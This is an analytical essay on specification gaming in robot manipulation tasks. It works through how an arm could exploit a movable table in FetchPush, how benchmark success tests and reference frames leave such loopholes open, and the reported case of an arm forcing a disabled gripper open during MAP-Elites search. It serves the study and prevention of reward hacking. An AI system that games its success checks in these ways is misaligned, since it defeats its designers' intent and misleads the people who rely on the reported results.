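Manuals for real robots make similar distinctions. *Cartesian control*, a guide to programming the humanoid robot NAO, contrasts a frame attached to the robot's torso with a world frame that stays fixed as the robot walks, and warns that using the wrong one could be disastrous. Universal Robots, which makes industrial arms, lets a programmer give each work station its own frame so the arm can repeat the same movements at every station. If someone shifts a workbench by 10 centimetres, the programmer can correct the bench's frame without changing the movements.

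Suppose the table's origin is at (*X*, *Y*) in the room and the table has turned through an angle *θ*. A point with table coordinates (*u*, *v*) has these room coordinates:

*x* = *X* + *u* cos *θ* − *v* sin *θ*

*y* = *Y* + *u* sin *θ* + *v* cos *θ*

The reverse conversion is

*u* = (*x* − *X*) cos *θ* + (*y* − *Y*) sin *θ*

*v* = −(*x* − *X*) sin *θ* + (*y* − *Y*) cos *θ*

For example, if the table's origin is at (1.30, 0.75) and the table is not turned, a block at (1.24, 0.70) in the room has table coordinates (−0.06, −0.05). If the table slides 0.15 metres along *x* and carries the block, the block's room coordinates become (1.39, 0.70), but its table coordinates are still (−0.06, −0.05). Turning the table also carries the block. If the block is 0.3 metres from the pivot, a 10-degree turn moves it about 5 centimetres through the room.

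The distance between the block and the target at any moment is the same in both frames, because the conversion shifts and turns both points together. The program can therefore do the subtraction in either frame, but it matters which frame the target's coordinates are constant in. A target with constant *x* and *y* stays still in the room, while a target with constant *u* and *v* moves with the table. If the table is a static body, the two targets never separate, and a designer has no reason to notice which one the program uses.

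### Carrying, jerking and ratcheting

The effect of the frame is easiest to see along a single line. Let the block start at 0 with the target 0.15 metres ahead. During the episode the table moves a distance *d* through the room and the block slips a distance *s* along the table, with both distances positive in the direction of the target. The block ends up at *d* + *s* in the room, so its final error is

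|0.15 − (*d* + *s*)| for a target fixed in the room

|0.15 − *s*| for a target fixed to the table

An ordinary push leaves the table alone and reaches both targets. The arm could also move the table in three other ways:

| Movement | *d* (m) | *s* (m) | Error for the room target (m) | Error for the table target (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary push | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Carrying: the table takes the block along | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
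| Jerking: the table shoots back and the block stays put | −0.15 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Ratcheting: the table moves slowly forward and snaps back, repeatedly | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |

Carrying the block on the table requires little skill. On a level table, friction can accelerate the block at up to *μg*, the friction coefficient times gravity, which is 4.9 metres per second squared for a coefficient of 0.5. A table that speeds up and then slows down at this limit carries the block 0.15 metres in 0.35 seconds, or about nine of the 50 actions in a FetchPush episode. If the table takes the episode's full two seconds, it only has to accelerate at 0.15 metres per second squared.

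Jerking is much harder. The table has to accelerate at more than *μg*, which Yako, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Vertical Vibratory Transport of Grasped Parts Using Impacts*, give as the requirement for making a part slip on a horizontal surface. But a table that only just exceeds this limit takes most of the block's position with it, because friction keeps dragging the block while it slips. Suppose the table speeds up and slows down at *r* times *μg*, and friction is equally strong whether the block is sticking or slipping. For a table that moves back a distance *D*, the slip is

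*s* = *D* × [(*r* − 1) ÷ (*r* + 1)]²

At twice the limit, the block slips by a ninth of the table's movement. For a 0.15-metre jerk to leave the block within 5 centimetres of the table target, the table must accelerate at about ten times the limit, or 49 metres per second squared. For a 20 kg table, this takes nearly 1,000 N on top of the force needed to overcome friction with the floor. A longer jerk needs less acceleration. At four times the limit, the table would have to move back about 0.28 metres.

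Ratcheting combines a gentle movement in one direction with a sharp one in the other. With a friction coefficient of 0.5, a cycle lasting half a second could work like this:

1. For 0.2 seconds the table accelerates forward at 2.45 metres per second squared, half the limit. The block rides along, and both move 4.9 centimetres.
2. For 0.1 seconds the table accelerates backward at 9.81 metres per second squared, twice the limit. The table reverses direction while the block slips forward along it.
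3. For the last 0.2 seconds the table slows down at 2.45 metres per second squared and comes to rest exactly where it started. Friction drags the block back a little until it sticks to the table again.

Each cycle moves the block 4.1 centimetres forward. After four cycles, or two seconds, the block has moved 16 centimetres and is less than 2 centimetres from both targets. Throughout, the table stays within about 6 centimetres of its starting place.

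Engineers use this cycle to move parts. Yako, Yuan and Salisbury (2026), in *Two Degree-of-Freedom Vibratory Transport in a Grasp*, built a gripper whose finger surfaces vibrate so that a part between them travels along the fingers, even straight up. Each surface returns to its starting point in every cycle. In their tests of a single finger, the surface vibrated 15 or 20 times a second and could travel at most 6.1 millimetres. For a level table, their formula for the part's average speed becomes

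*v* = (*a*_s ÷ 2*f*) × [1 ÷ (1 + *a*_s ÷ *a*_max) − 1 ÷ (1 + *a*_s ÷ *μg*)]

where *a*_s is the gentle acceleration, *a*_max is the sharp one and *f* is the number of cycles per second. The half-second cycle above gives 8.2 centimetres per second. On their cast-iron test surfaces, the coefficient averaged 0.44 for sticking and 0.34 for slipping. A difference in this direction helps, because the part loses less ground while it slips.

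### Why testing both targets isn't enough

A designer might try to prevent these movements by requiring the block to finish within 0.05 metres of both targets. Then *d* + *s* and *s* must each lie between 0.10 and 0.20 metres. The table's net movement *d* is the difference between them, so it can be almost 0.10 metres in either direction. For example, if the table moves 0.098 metres forward and the block slips 0.101 metres, both errors are 0.049 metres and the episode counts as a success. In general, the table can move by up to twice the tolerance.

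A smaller tolerance would reduce this allowance but wouldn't exclude ratcheting. With the right timing, ratcheting can leave the block, table and gripper exactly where an ordinary push would, with the block and table at rest. A test that reads only the final state therefore gives the same result in both cases, even if it includes the table's final position and velocity. To distinguish them, the program needs a record of how the table moved during the episode.

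The choice of frame also affects what an arm is likely to learn. The Farama Foundation's *Multi-goal API* describes an interface that calculates the reward from the achieved goal, the desired goal and a dictionary of extra information. A designer could therefore measure success relative to the table by reporting both goals in table coordinates. This would change which accidents HER can reinforce.

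In room coordinates, HER can reinforce a 9-centimetre drift of the table with the block on it. In table coordinates the block hasn't moved, so the relabelled episode doesn't reinforce moving the table. But if a sharp knock shifts the table 9 centimetres while the block stays where it was in the room, HER can reinforce the knock only in table coordinates.

The frame therefore determines which exploit is rewarded, while a movable table makes all of them possible. The exploits aren't equally likely. An arm moving at random could carry the block by leaning on the table, whereas jerking requires a violent blow and ratcheting requires a timed sequence. Fixing the target to the table would probably make the arm less likely to learn to move the table, but making the table a static body would remove the problem.

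### Whether carrying counts as sliding

One could reasonably object that if only the outcome matters, carrying is an unexpected but fair solution, since the block did reach the target. Plappert and colleagues describe the task as moving the box to a target location on the table, and they mention rolling without treating it as a fault. Other designers have explicitly left the method open. In the cabinet tasks of *ManiSkill* (2021), a set of simulated tasks for robot arms, the robot can open a door by its handle or by grabbing its side.

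The reply depends on the intended outcome. "A target location on the table" could mean a point in the room or a place on the table's surface. In everyday requests, a phrase like this usually means a place on the surface. Someone who asks for a glass at the far end of a table wouldn't be satisfied if a helper moved the table until the glass stood where the far end used to be.

Whether carrying the block counts as specification gaming can depend on which of the two definitions is used. If the designer only wanted the block at a point in the room, carrying it there achieves the intended outcome, so it isn't specification gaming under the 2020 definition by Krakovna and colleagues. Under the definition by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, carrying counts if it scores highly and nobody meant the arm to do it. If the designer wanted the block to travel across the table top, carrying counts under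 both definitions.

FetchPush's designers seem to have cared how the block reached the target, since they locked the robot's fingers to rule out grasping. Farama's documentation is more explicit, describing the task as moving the block "by pushing with its gripper". Carrying the block on the table doesn't fit that description, because the gripper pushes the table and friction moves the block. The reward formula doesn't include the requirement that the gripper push the block.

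Krakovna's entry on Chopra's report uses the word "slide", which is more demanding than "move". Compared with "the block is at the target", a request to slide the block on the table normally adds four conditions:

- The block moves relative to the table top. This rules out carrying.
- The block stays in contact with the table and doesn't roll. This rules out lifting, and also the rolling that trained arms often do.
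- The table stays still, so that the block's movement along the table is also its movement through the room. This rules out jerking and ratcheting.
- The arm moves the block by pushing it, directly or with a tool.

Only the first two conditions belong to the meaning of "slide". A block on a jerked table does slide, because the two surfaces move against each other, and a ratcheted block slides in every cycle. The other two conditions are background assumptions, which people rarely state because tables don't usually move. Replacing the goal "at the target" with a literal test for sliding would therefore exclude carrying but still allow ratcheting.

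Carrying the block isn't sliding it, but it does satisfy an instruction to simply move the block to a point in the room. The objection holds if the designer wanted nothing more than that. It fails for FetchPush as Farama describes it and for the task in Krakovna's entry.

The Farama Foundation's *Slide* documents FetchSlide, a puck task whose reward, like FetchPush's, uses only the distance between the puck and the target. Despite its name, the task may therefore not test whether the puck slides. If FetchSlide's long, slippery table could move, its low friction would make it harder to carry the puck on the table and easier to jerk the table out from under it. With a friction coefficient of 0.05, for instance, the puck would slip once the table accelerated faster than about 0.5 metres per second squared.

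### Tasks in which the support should move

In some tasks, carrying is the correct solution. Roboticists use the name "waiter's problem" for moving objects on a tray without gripping them. The goal is a position in the room, and the objects must not slide off or tip over on the way. In the notation above, the robot should move the tray by *d* = 0.15 metres and keep *s* at 0.

*Robust Nonprehensile Object Transportation with Uncertain Inertial Parameters* (2024) builds both requirements into its planner, which searches for a movement that brings the robot's hand to the desired position, subject to constraints that keep the object from moving relative to the tray. These constraints depend on the object's shape, its friction with the tray and how its mass is distributed. The method allows for uncertainty about the object's mass and centre of mass, because the contents of a box, for example,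 may be unknown.

In *Robotic Nonprehensile Object Transportation with a Hanging Tray*, Heins and Schoellig (2026) hung the tray from the robot's hand on ropes. An object on a level tray slips if the tray accelerates faster than *μg*. A hanging tray tilts as the robot speeds up. If the robot accelerated steadily at *a* and the tray stopped swinging, the tray would settle at an angle whose tangent is *a* ÷ *g*. The object would then press straight into the tray and would not need friction to stay in place.

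In practice the tray swings, so Heins and Schoellig added a controller that damps the swinging when the robot arrives. The robot's wheeled base moves while its arm stays still. In simulations and on a real robot, objects slid much less on the hanging tray than on a rigidly held one, and liquids sloshed less. Their simulation also checks at each step that *s* stays at 0, by searching for friction forces that could keep the object in place on the tray, and it stops if there are none.

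The 2021 version of *ManiSkill* has a similar task, MoveBucket, in which the robot must lift a bucket of balls onto a platform. The robot succeeds if the bucket is upright on or above the platform, stays still for a while and still contains all the balls. The test checks the bucket's position relative to the platform and the balls' positions relative to the bucket. Moving the balls by moving their container is not cheating in this task.

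Moving an object on a tray is physically the same as moving it on a movable table, so a recording of the movement can't show whether carrying the object was legitimate. That depends on whether the person who set the task wanted the support to move.

### Frames in current benchmarks

Benchmarks differ in what they compare the object with. The documentation for the current version of ManiSkill, *Table-Top 2 Finger Gripper Tasks*, lists several kinds of test for the same kind of arm. UniROS's *UR5e — Push* describes a pushing task in which the program reads the cube's position in the frame of the robot's base and gives the goal in the same frame.

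| Task | What the test compares | Which movement could exploit it |
|---|---|---|
| FetchPush | Block and a target in the world frame | The table carries the block to the target |
| ManiSkill: PushCube | Cube and a target in front of its starting place | The table carries the cube, if the target stays still in the room |
| ManiSkill: PullCubeTool | Cube and a region around the arm's base | The base moves towards the cube |
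| ManiSkill: PlaceSphere | Sphere and a shallow bin | The bin moves under the sphere |
| UniROS: UR5e push | Cube and a goal in the frame of the robot's base | The base moves and takes the goal with it |

The last column matters only if the scene element listed there can move. A designer can use it as a list of what to check in each model file. In PullCubeTool, for example, a loose table could still carry the cube towards the arm, but a loose base would be a second weakness that FetchPush doesn't have.

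PushCube's test also requires the cube to be "still on the table", but a cube that moves with the table meets this requirement. The target's centre is 0.2 metres in front of the cube's starting place and the tolerance is 0.1 metres, so the table would only have to carry the cube slightly more than 0.1 metres.

The UniROS task also runs on a physical robot, where a camera system tracks the cube. A camera normally measures positions in its own frame, so someone has to convert its readings to the frame of the robot's base before comparing them with a goal in that frame. UniROS has a setting for this conversion, but it is empty by default. If the program received readings in the wrong frame, the reward would favour the wrong place on the table, even if nothing in the scene had moved by accident.

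Benchmarks that give robots instructions in ordinary language often use a verb that their tests don't check. *CALVIN* (Mees, Hermann and colleagues, 2021) has 34 tasks at a simulated desk, with instructions collected from people. One instruction for a pushing task is "go slide the blue block to the left". The test ignores how the block travelled and compares only the first and last steps of a sequence. It counts a push if the block has moved more than 10 centimetres and is touching a surface in both steps.

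*THE COLOSSEUM* (2024), which tests whether robot controllers can cope with changes to a scene, includes a task to slide a block to a target square. The robot succeeds if any part of the block is inside the target area. In another task, the robot is told to grab a stick and use it to drag a cube to the square. The success test is the same, and it doesn't check whether the robot used the stick.

*LeCompass* (2026) separates reaching a target from completing the task. In its cube task, the target counts as reached if the cube is ever within 4 centimetres of it, even at the very start, and "contact, pick, and carry are not prerequisites". To complete the task, the robot must also let go of the cube, and an observation taken after the release must show the cube at the target. This excludes cases where the cube only passes through the target, but it doesn't check what moved the cube there.

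*ELMO* (2026) introduces Blocks, a set of tasks with a check that could detect the table carrying a cube, although the check may exist for other reasons. The tasks are meant to stop controllers from succeeding without following the instruction. The robot has to move a named cube at least 7 centimetres in a given direction while the cube stays near the height of the table top. The test also checks whether any other cube has moved more than 3 centimetres. A table that carried the named cube 7 centimetres would normally carry any other cubes on it just as far, and the check would detect their movement.

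## The report of an arm that forced its closed gripper open

In the second case, an arm was supposed to move a small box to as many places as possible. The experimenters then disabled its gripper so that the fingers could not open or close, but the arm hit the box in a way that forced the fingers apart and left the box held firmly between them.

Ecarlat, Cully, Maestre and Doncieux described the original experiment in a 2015 paper, *Learning a high diversity of object manipulations through an evolutionary-based babbling*. The disabled gripper became known through Lehman and colleagues, whose collection has a paragraph and four captioned pictures about it and links to a video. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* lists Lehman and colleagues as its source.

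This report is better evidence than the single sentence about the table. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for first-hand accounts, received 90 submissions, and made everyone who wrote a chosen submission a co-author of the collection. Cully, Maestre and Doncieux are among the co-authors, so three of the four people who wrote the original paper put their names to the description of the forced grasp.

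The description doesn't specify the robot, the simulator, the number of trials or how many controllers the search produced. It also doesn't state that the arm was simulated, although the search method normally needs many thousands of trials, which would take far too long on a physical arm. It cites the 2015 paper for the results with a working gripper but gives no separate citation for the follow-up with the disabled one, so the follow-up may have come later.

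Ecarlat and colleagues' 2015 paper was short because they wrote it for a workshop that limited papers to two pages. The workshop, held at IROS, a large robotics conference, was about how robots learn what can be done with objects. The IROS 2015 Workshop's *Call for contributions* (2015), which set the page limit, also invited late-breaking results and allowed a small video. Authors presented their work as posters, mainly during the coffee and lunch breaks. Lehman and colleagues' reference list places the workshop at IROS 2016, but the programme of the IROS 2015 Workshop (2015) dates it to 28 September 2015, in Hamburg.

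### How MAP-Elites collects controllers

The "babbling" in the paper's title means trying out movements without a set task to find out their effects. Maestre and Doncieux worked at ISIR, a robotics institute in Paris that still studies this problem. ISIR's *Open ended learning in robotics* explains that many of a robot's movements have no effect on anything, so a robot that moves at random learns little about the objects around it.

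Ecarlat and colleagues used MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites. It is a form of evolutionary search, but it doesn't look for a single winner. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, contrast it with traditional search algorithms, which return only the best solution they find. MAP-Elites returns a whole map of solutions, with the best one found for each kind of outcome. For the box, it works like this:

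1. The experimenters choose which outcome to record, here the place where the box ends up, and divide the possible outcomes into cells.
2. The program generates some random controllers, simulates each one, and files it under the cell where it left the box.
3. The program picks one of the stored controllers, copies it and alters the copy at random.
4. It simulates the altered copy and looks up where the box ended up.
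5. If that cell is empty, the program stores the copy there. If the cell is occupied, the copy replaces the occupant only if it scores better.
6. The program goes back to step 3 and repeats the cycle until it has used up its budget of trials.

Suppose the cells are squares with sides of 5 centimetres, numbered from a corner of the table. A box at position (*x*, *y*) is then in cell

(*i*, *j*) = (⌊*x* ÷ 0.05⌋, ⌊*y* ÷ 0.05⌋)

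where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down to a whole number. A controller that leaves the box at (0.12, 0.33) goes into cell (2, 6). If an altered copy leaves it at (0.17, 0.33), the copy goes into cell (3, 6), and if that cell is empty the program keeps the copy however clumsy it is. If another copy leaves the box at (0.14, 0.31), it has to compete with the original for cell (2, 6). The score that decides this could be, for example, how little the arm moved. Lehman and colleagues don't say what score Ecarlat and colleagues used.

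At first, most random controllers miss the box and leave it in the cell where it started, so the program keeps only one of them. The program also keeps the first controller that knocks the box into another cell, and altered copies of that controller are likely to touch the box too.

A grid of cells works only if the experimenters record just a few numbers per outcome. With ten intervals per number, two numbers give 100 cells and six give a million. *Using Centroidal Voronoi Tessellations to Scale Up the Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites Algorithm* (Vassiliades, Chatzilygeroudis and Mouret, 2016) describes a version that divides the outcomes into a chosen number of regions, however many numbers describe them. A box's position takes only two or three numbers, so an ordinary grid is enough.

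Lehman and colleagues also describe earlier work by Cully and others, in which MAP-Elites filled a cell that its users had believed impossible to fill. A six-legged robot had to keep walking after losing a leg or a motor. The outcome consisted of six numbers, the fraction of time that each foot touched the ground, and the search looked for the fastest gait in each cell. One cell required walking with no foot touching the ground, and the search found a gait in which the robot flipped onto its back and walked on its elbows. This met the condition because the program ignored the first few tenths of a second of each trial, before the gait had settled.

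### The grasp with a disabled gripper

Lehman and colleagues report that, with a working gripper, the search produced controllers that moved the box, grasped it and even threw it into a basket in front of the robot, as the experimenters had hoped. (They write that the controllers moved the box "onto the table", but it started there, so they presumably mean from place to place.)

In the follow-up, the experimenters expected the arm to do little more than push clumsily, because it could no longer open its fingers around the box. Instead, the search found "ways to hit the box" that forced the gripper open. The plural suggests it found more than one such controller, but Lehman and colleagues don't say how many, or how many of the cells they filled.

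The pictures show one of these movements in four stages:

1. The arm is in its starting position with the gripper closed.
2. The arm pushes the box towards its own base.
3. The arm brings the gripper closer to the base and then sweeps it quickly across the table. During the sweep, the box forces the fingers open and ends up between them.
4. The arm moves the gripper to a new position, still holding the box.

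The second stage probably prepares for the third. If the gripper moves closer to the base than the box is, it can pick up speed before it hits the box on the way out. This is an inference, because the caption doesn't give the direction of the sweep.

It also makes sense that the sweep is fast. A loose box resists a slow push only through friction with the table. If the box weighs 100 grams and the friction coefficient is 0.5, that resistance is at most

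0.5 × 0.1 × 9.81 ≈ 0.5 newtons

and the box pushes back on the fingers no harder than that. If a gripper moving at 1 metre per second hits the same box and brings it up to full speed in five thousandths of a second, the average force is

0.1 × 1 ÷ 0.005 = 20 newtons

This is about 40 times as much. The mass, speed and duration of the impact are only example values. Whether 20 newtons would force the fingers apart depends on how the experimenters had disabled them.

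Lehman and colleagues write that the forced grasp in effect re-enabled the gripper, undermining the experimenters' intent. They list the case under "unintended debugging", which covers searches that exploit bugs in a simulation or in hardware, although they don't identify a bug in this case. They don't list it under misspecified fitness functions, their category for formulas that reward the wrong thing.

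In a similar case from 1996, Moriarty and Miikkulainen were evolving neural networks to make a simulated arm called OSCAR-6 reach a point in mid-air. After a change to the simulator, evolution took five times as long. When they watched the arm, they found that a bug had disabled its main motor, so it could no longer turn directly towards distant targets. The arm slowly bent its elbow away from the target and then whipped it back, which swung the whole robot round. It repeated this until it reached the target.

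The motor on OSCAR-6 was disabled by accident, and the researchers looked for the cause because the search had become slow. In the gripper experiment, the experimenters knew the gripper was disabled and were surprised by how much the arm could still do.

### The gripper hit the box, not the table

Lehman and colleagues describe the gripper hitting the box, in almost the same words in the 2018 preprint and the 2020 journal version. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* also has the arm hitting the box. People sometimes retell the case as an arm that banged its gripper against the table to open it. The description mentions the table only as the surface the gripper sweeps across, which would be easy to misremember as a blow against the table. The other case, in which an arm moved a table, may add to the confusion.

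The fingers may also have touched the table, since a gripper sweeping at the height of a small box passes close to the surface. Neither the text nor the caption mentions this, and both attribute the opening of the fingers to contact with the box. The linked video is better evidence of whether the fingers touched the table than any written description.

The two versions describe different movements. If the arm had opened its gripper on the table, it would still have had to get the open fingers around the box without being able to close them on command. When the gripper hits the box, the fingers part around it, so the opening and the grasp happen together. The arm also needs only the object it is supposed to move and the surface under it, whereas the arm in Chopra's report exploited a part of the scene that was supposed to stay still.

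### Why the search would find such a movement

An arm that grips the box can lift it to places where pushing can't move it. If the experimenters record the box's height as well as its position on the table, and divide a space 60 centimetres long, wide and high into 5-centimetre cubes, the map has 12 × 12 × 12, or 1,728, cells. An arm that holds the box can fill cells in every layer, but one that slides it along the table can fill at most the 144 cells at table height, a twelfth of the map.

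Lehman and colleagues describe the aim as moving the box to different locations on the table, which may mean that the experimenters didn't record its height. A grasp would still help. Where a pushed box stops depends on where the gripper touched it, how it turned and how far it slid, so a small change to the controller can send it somewhere quite different. A held box moves with the gripper, so if an altered copy of a grasping controller ends its movement 5 centimetres farther to the left, the box does too, usually in the next cell. Once the search has stored one forced grasp, its altered copies can fill the surrounding cells one after another. This fits Lehman and colleagues' remark that the gripper could move to a broad range of positions once it held the box.

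MAP-Elites also keeps controllers from which a forced grasp could develop. In an ordinary evolutionary search for a way to move the box to a target far from the base, a controller that pushed the box towards the base would score badly and soon disappear. MAP-Elites keeps it because it is the best controller so far for a cell near the base. A random change to the end of its movement could then add a fast sweep. The pictured grasp begins with a push towards the base, although Lehman and colleagues don't trace which controllers it descended from.

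The forced grasp only had to happen once. If it left the box in an empty cell, the program stored the controller that produced it, and in a simulation that gives the same result every time, that controller would repeat the grasp exactly. MAP-Elites and HER can both make use of an accidental result. HER relabels the attempt and uses it to train a single controller, while MAP-Elites stores the controller under the outcome it produced.

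As Lehman and colleagues describe it, the objective measured where the box ended up and not what the fingers did, so a controller that forced the gripper open got the same credit as one that pushed the box to the same place. The experimenters relied on the disabled gripper to rule out grasping. If they had also rejected every trial in which the fingers moved apart, the search would have discarded the forced grasp along with any other movement that opened the gripper.

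The goal's reference frame did not matter in this case because the table, the room and the robot's base did not move relative to each other. Measuring the box's position from the table instead of the room would only have renumbered the cells.

### Current searches for diverse movements

MAP-Elites is a quality-diversity algorithm, which means it looks for many different solutions that work well. Roboticists at Sorbonne University, which includes ISIR, still use such algorithms to teach robots to handle objects.

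One use of quality-diversity algorithms is grasping. In *Architecture ROS2 pour le déploiement de saisies diverses*, Tarsi, Garrabé and colleagues (2026) start from a three-dimensional model of an object and use such an algorithm to find many different ways of gripping it. They simulate only the robot's hand during this stage, so the search doesn't waste trials on arm movements that never reach the object. Their system then selects one of the stored grasps for the robot to carry out. At that point, a grasp that works only because of a quirk in the simulator can be rejected.

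Another use is handling objects with moving parts, such as doors and drawers. *Manipulation of Articulated Objects Using Trajectory Primitives Learned Through Simulation* (Kappel, 2026) presents QDTraj, a method that generates a set of different movements for a task involving one joint of an object, such as opening a drawer. A drawer has no motor, so the robot has to push or pull on it to move its joint. In the 2015 case, the box moved the gripper's joints in much the same way, by pressing on the fingers from outside.

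## What it means to disable a gripper

Lehman and colleagues describe the arm's gripper as "crippled, preventing it from opening and closing", but don't explain how the experimenters disabled it. The method matters because a hard enough blow can force open a gripper disabled in some ways but not in others.

### Ways to disable a finger

To move a finger, the controller sends a command to a motor, and the motor's force moves the finger along its joint. An experimenter can interrupt this sequence at any point.

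A command lock stops the controller from opening or closing the gripper, but it doesn't lock the joint itself, so an outside force can still move the fingers. If the motor is on and set to hold the gripper closed, it pushes the fingers back together whenever something parts them, often like a spring and up to some maximum force. If the motor is off, only friction and the fingers' inertia resist a push.

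A position lock acts on the finger itself. The designer can delete the joint, which makes the finger and the hand a single rigid piece, or have the program repeatedly reset the finger to its closed position.

In dm_robotics.panda, a software package for a commercial arm called the Panda, a finger's position and the command sent to its motor are separate numbers. One function sets both by writing the requested positions into the finger joints, then doubling the first finger's position and dividing by 0.08 to get the matching command. A finger at 0.02 metres therefore gives a command of 0.5. If a programmer changed only the position, the motor would pull the finger back towards the position set by the old command. If only the command changed, the finger would have to travel to its new position, and an obstacle could stop it on the way.

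| State of the gripper | When a box hits the fingers | Once the box is between them |
|---|---|---|
| Command lock, motor holding the fingers closed | They open if the blow is hard enough | They squeeze the box |
| Command lock, joints limp | They open easily | They hardly squeeze it |
| Position lock, no joint | They stay closed | The box can't get in |
| Position lock, program resets the fingers | They open until the next reset | The program moves them back, into the box if necessary |

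Ecarlat's arm forced its fingers open and then held the box firmly. Limp fingers would open but wouldn't grip firmly, and fingers without joints wouldn't open at all. The gripper was therefore most likely disabled by a command lock, with the motor still holding the fingers closed. A slightly soft position lock would also explain the behavior, because a soft constraint like FetchPush's weld would act on the fingers much like a motor closing them.

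### How hard the arm has to hit the box

The figures in this example are only an illustration, since Lehman and colleagues give none. Suppose a motor holds each of two fingers closed like a spring with a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre. A box 4 centimetres wide forces each finger 2 centimetres open, so each finger presses on it with

1,000 × 0.02 = 20 newtons

With a friction coefficient of 0.5 at the two contacts, the grip can hold

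2 × 0.5 × 20 ÷ 9.81 ≈ 2 kg

If the box weighs 100 grams, the gripper could hold about twenty times its weight.

The force that keeps the gripper shut also grips the box once it is between the fingers. The controller doesn't need to send a new command to close, because the existing command to stay closed makes the motor squeeze anything between the fingers. A stronger motor makes the gripper harder to force open, but it also tightens the grip on anything that gets in.

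Parting the fingers takes energy. A spring of stiffness *k* that moves a distance *x* stores ½*kx*², so the two fingers together store

2 × ½ × 1,000 × 0.02² = 0.4 joules

If a gripper of mass *M* hits a free box of mass *m* at speed *v*, only part of its energy can go into opening the fingers, because the gripper and the box keep moving together afterwards. The part available is

*E* = ½ × [*M* × *m* ÷ (*M* + *m*)] × *v*²

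With a 0.1 kg box, a 1 kg gripper must move at about 3 metres per second to supply 0.4 joules. It then has 4.5 joules of kinetic energy, but only about an eleventh of that can open the fingers. The weight of the arm behind the gripper hardly lowers the required speed, since even an infinitely heavy gripper would need to move at 2.8 metres per second.

A slow push against the box would not come close to opening the fingers, because the force on them could not exceed the box's friction with the table, which is half a newton. If a corner of the box pointed into the gap between the fingertips, with each face at 45 degrees to the push, half a newton would move each finger only a quarter of a millimetre, even if the fingers were frictionless. If the box were jammed against something solid, a steady push of 40 newtons would open the fingers fully at any speed.

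The estimate of 3 metres per second is a minimum, because the box also loses energy to friction as it slides in. With a coefficient of 0.5 and the same 45-degree corner, the work triples to 1.2 joules and the required speed rises to about 5 metres per second. A corner that gets only partway in will slip out, because at this coefficient friction can hold a wedge only if its faces are within about 27 degrees of its direction of entry. The box therefore must end up with its flat sides against the fingers. This fits Lehman and colleagues' remark that the gripper had to hit the box "in just the right way".

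The required speed also depends on how stiffly the motor holds the fingers. Leaving out friction on the way in, the same gripper and box give:

| Stiffness per finger | Force per finger | Mass the grip can hold | Speed needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 N/m | 1 N | 0.1 kg | 0.7 m/s |
| 1,000 N/m | 20 N | 2 kg | 3 m/s |
| 10,000 N/m | 200 N | 20 kg | 9 m/s |

At a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, the fingers can only just hold the box, and at 10,000 few arms could hit it fast enough to force them open. Capping the motor's force makes the fingers easier to open but weakens their grip. With a stiffness of 1,000 newtons per metre and a cap of 10 newtons per finger, the arm would need to move at about 2.6 metres per second to force the fingers open, and it could hold 1 kg.

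### A dead motor on a joint that still turned

The rest of an arm can still move a limp joint. After a bug disabled the main motor of Moriarty and Miikkulainen's OSCAR-6 arm, the robot turned itself by whipping its elbow. The main joint can't have been locked in position, because then no elbow movement would have turned the robot.

If the elbow alone turned the robot, the joint must also have had some friction. On a frictionless joint, bending the elbow one way turns the rest of the robot the other way, and bending it back undoes the turn, whatever the speed. With friction, the robot stays still during a slow bend, but an abrupt stop at the end of the return swing can turn it. The robot can repeat the cycle to turn a little further each time, much as a movable table could shift a block in small steps.

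As a rough example, suppose the forearm and the whole robot turn about the same axis, with moments of inertia (resistance to being turned) of 0.5 and 2 kg m². The elbow speeds up gently enough for friction to hold the rest of the robot still, then stops suddenly after reaching 2 radians per second. The whole robot then turns at 0.5 radians per second, and a friction torque of 2 newton metres stops it after about 7 degrees. A quarter turn would take 13 of these movements.

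### How current tasks keep the gripper closed

Plappert and colleagues say they locked FetchPush's fingers to prevent grasping, but they don't say how. The Farama Foundation's list of FetchPush actions includes a fourth number but doesn't name it or describe its effect. The foundation's *Pick And Place*, which documents a related task where the arm may grasp the box, links the fourth number to both finger joints. FetchPush therefore seems to have at least a command lock. The fingers still have joints, because the controller's observations include the joints' positions and velocities.

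The documentation doesn't specify whether the program also resets the finger positions. The environment's code would show whether it does, and how often. If the program resets the fingers at every simulator step, a finger knocked outwards at 1 metre per second moves 2 millimetres before the program puts it back. If it resets them only after each action, the finger can move 4 centimetres in the 0.04 seconds between resets, enough to let in a small box. The reset would then place the closed fingers inside the box, and the simulator would push the overlapping shapes apart, possibly with great force.

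Even if FetchPush has only a command lock, its arm may be too slow to force the fingers open. The 2017 forerunner's limit of 5 centimetres per action is 1.25 metres per second along one axis at 25 actions per second. By the formula above, an arm moving at this speed could open fingers with a stiffness of up to about 180 newtons per metre, again ignoring friction on the way in.

The UR5e push task from UniROS leaves the gripper out of the action list. The controller sends either six joint commands or three displacements of the hand. At the start of each episode, the program commands the gripper's knuckle joint to 0.7 radians, which closes the gripper so that it serves as a flat paddle. The documentation describes the gripper as "held closed throughout" but gives no holding force. This is a command lock, probably with the motor holding the fingers closed. The cube is 4 centimetres wide, so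 it would have to push each finger open by about 2 centimetres, as in the example.

UniROS also offers the task on a physical robot. A program cannot instantly reset the position of a real finger, so locking a real gripper in position requires hardware such as a clamp, a bolt or a brake.

In panda-gym, a set of simulated tasks for the Panda arm, the "block_gripper" option disables the fingers. The documentation explains it only as "whether the gripper is blocked". *SPRINQL* (2024), which used these tasks to test a method for learning from imperfect demonstrations, describes the gripper as remaining closed in the pushing task and fixed in a closed position in the sliding task. Either description could fit a command lock or a position lock.

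### Whether the forced grasp broke a rule

According to Lehman and colleagues, the forced grasp undermined the experimenters' intent. Yet they list the six-legged robot that walked on its elbows under "legitimate solutions that go beyond experimenter expectations". In both cases, MAP-Elites found a way to do something the researchers had thought impossible. Lehman and colleagues don't give an explicit argument for treating the cases differently, but these premises would support one:

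- The experimenters disabled the gripper to rule out grasping, and not just to make the task harder.
- The forced grasp defeated that purpose.
- Elbow walking didn't defeat the purpose of any condition that the researchers had set.

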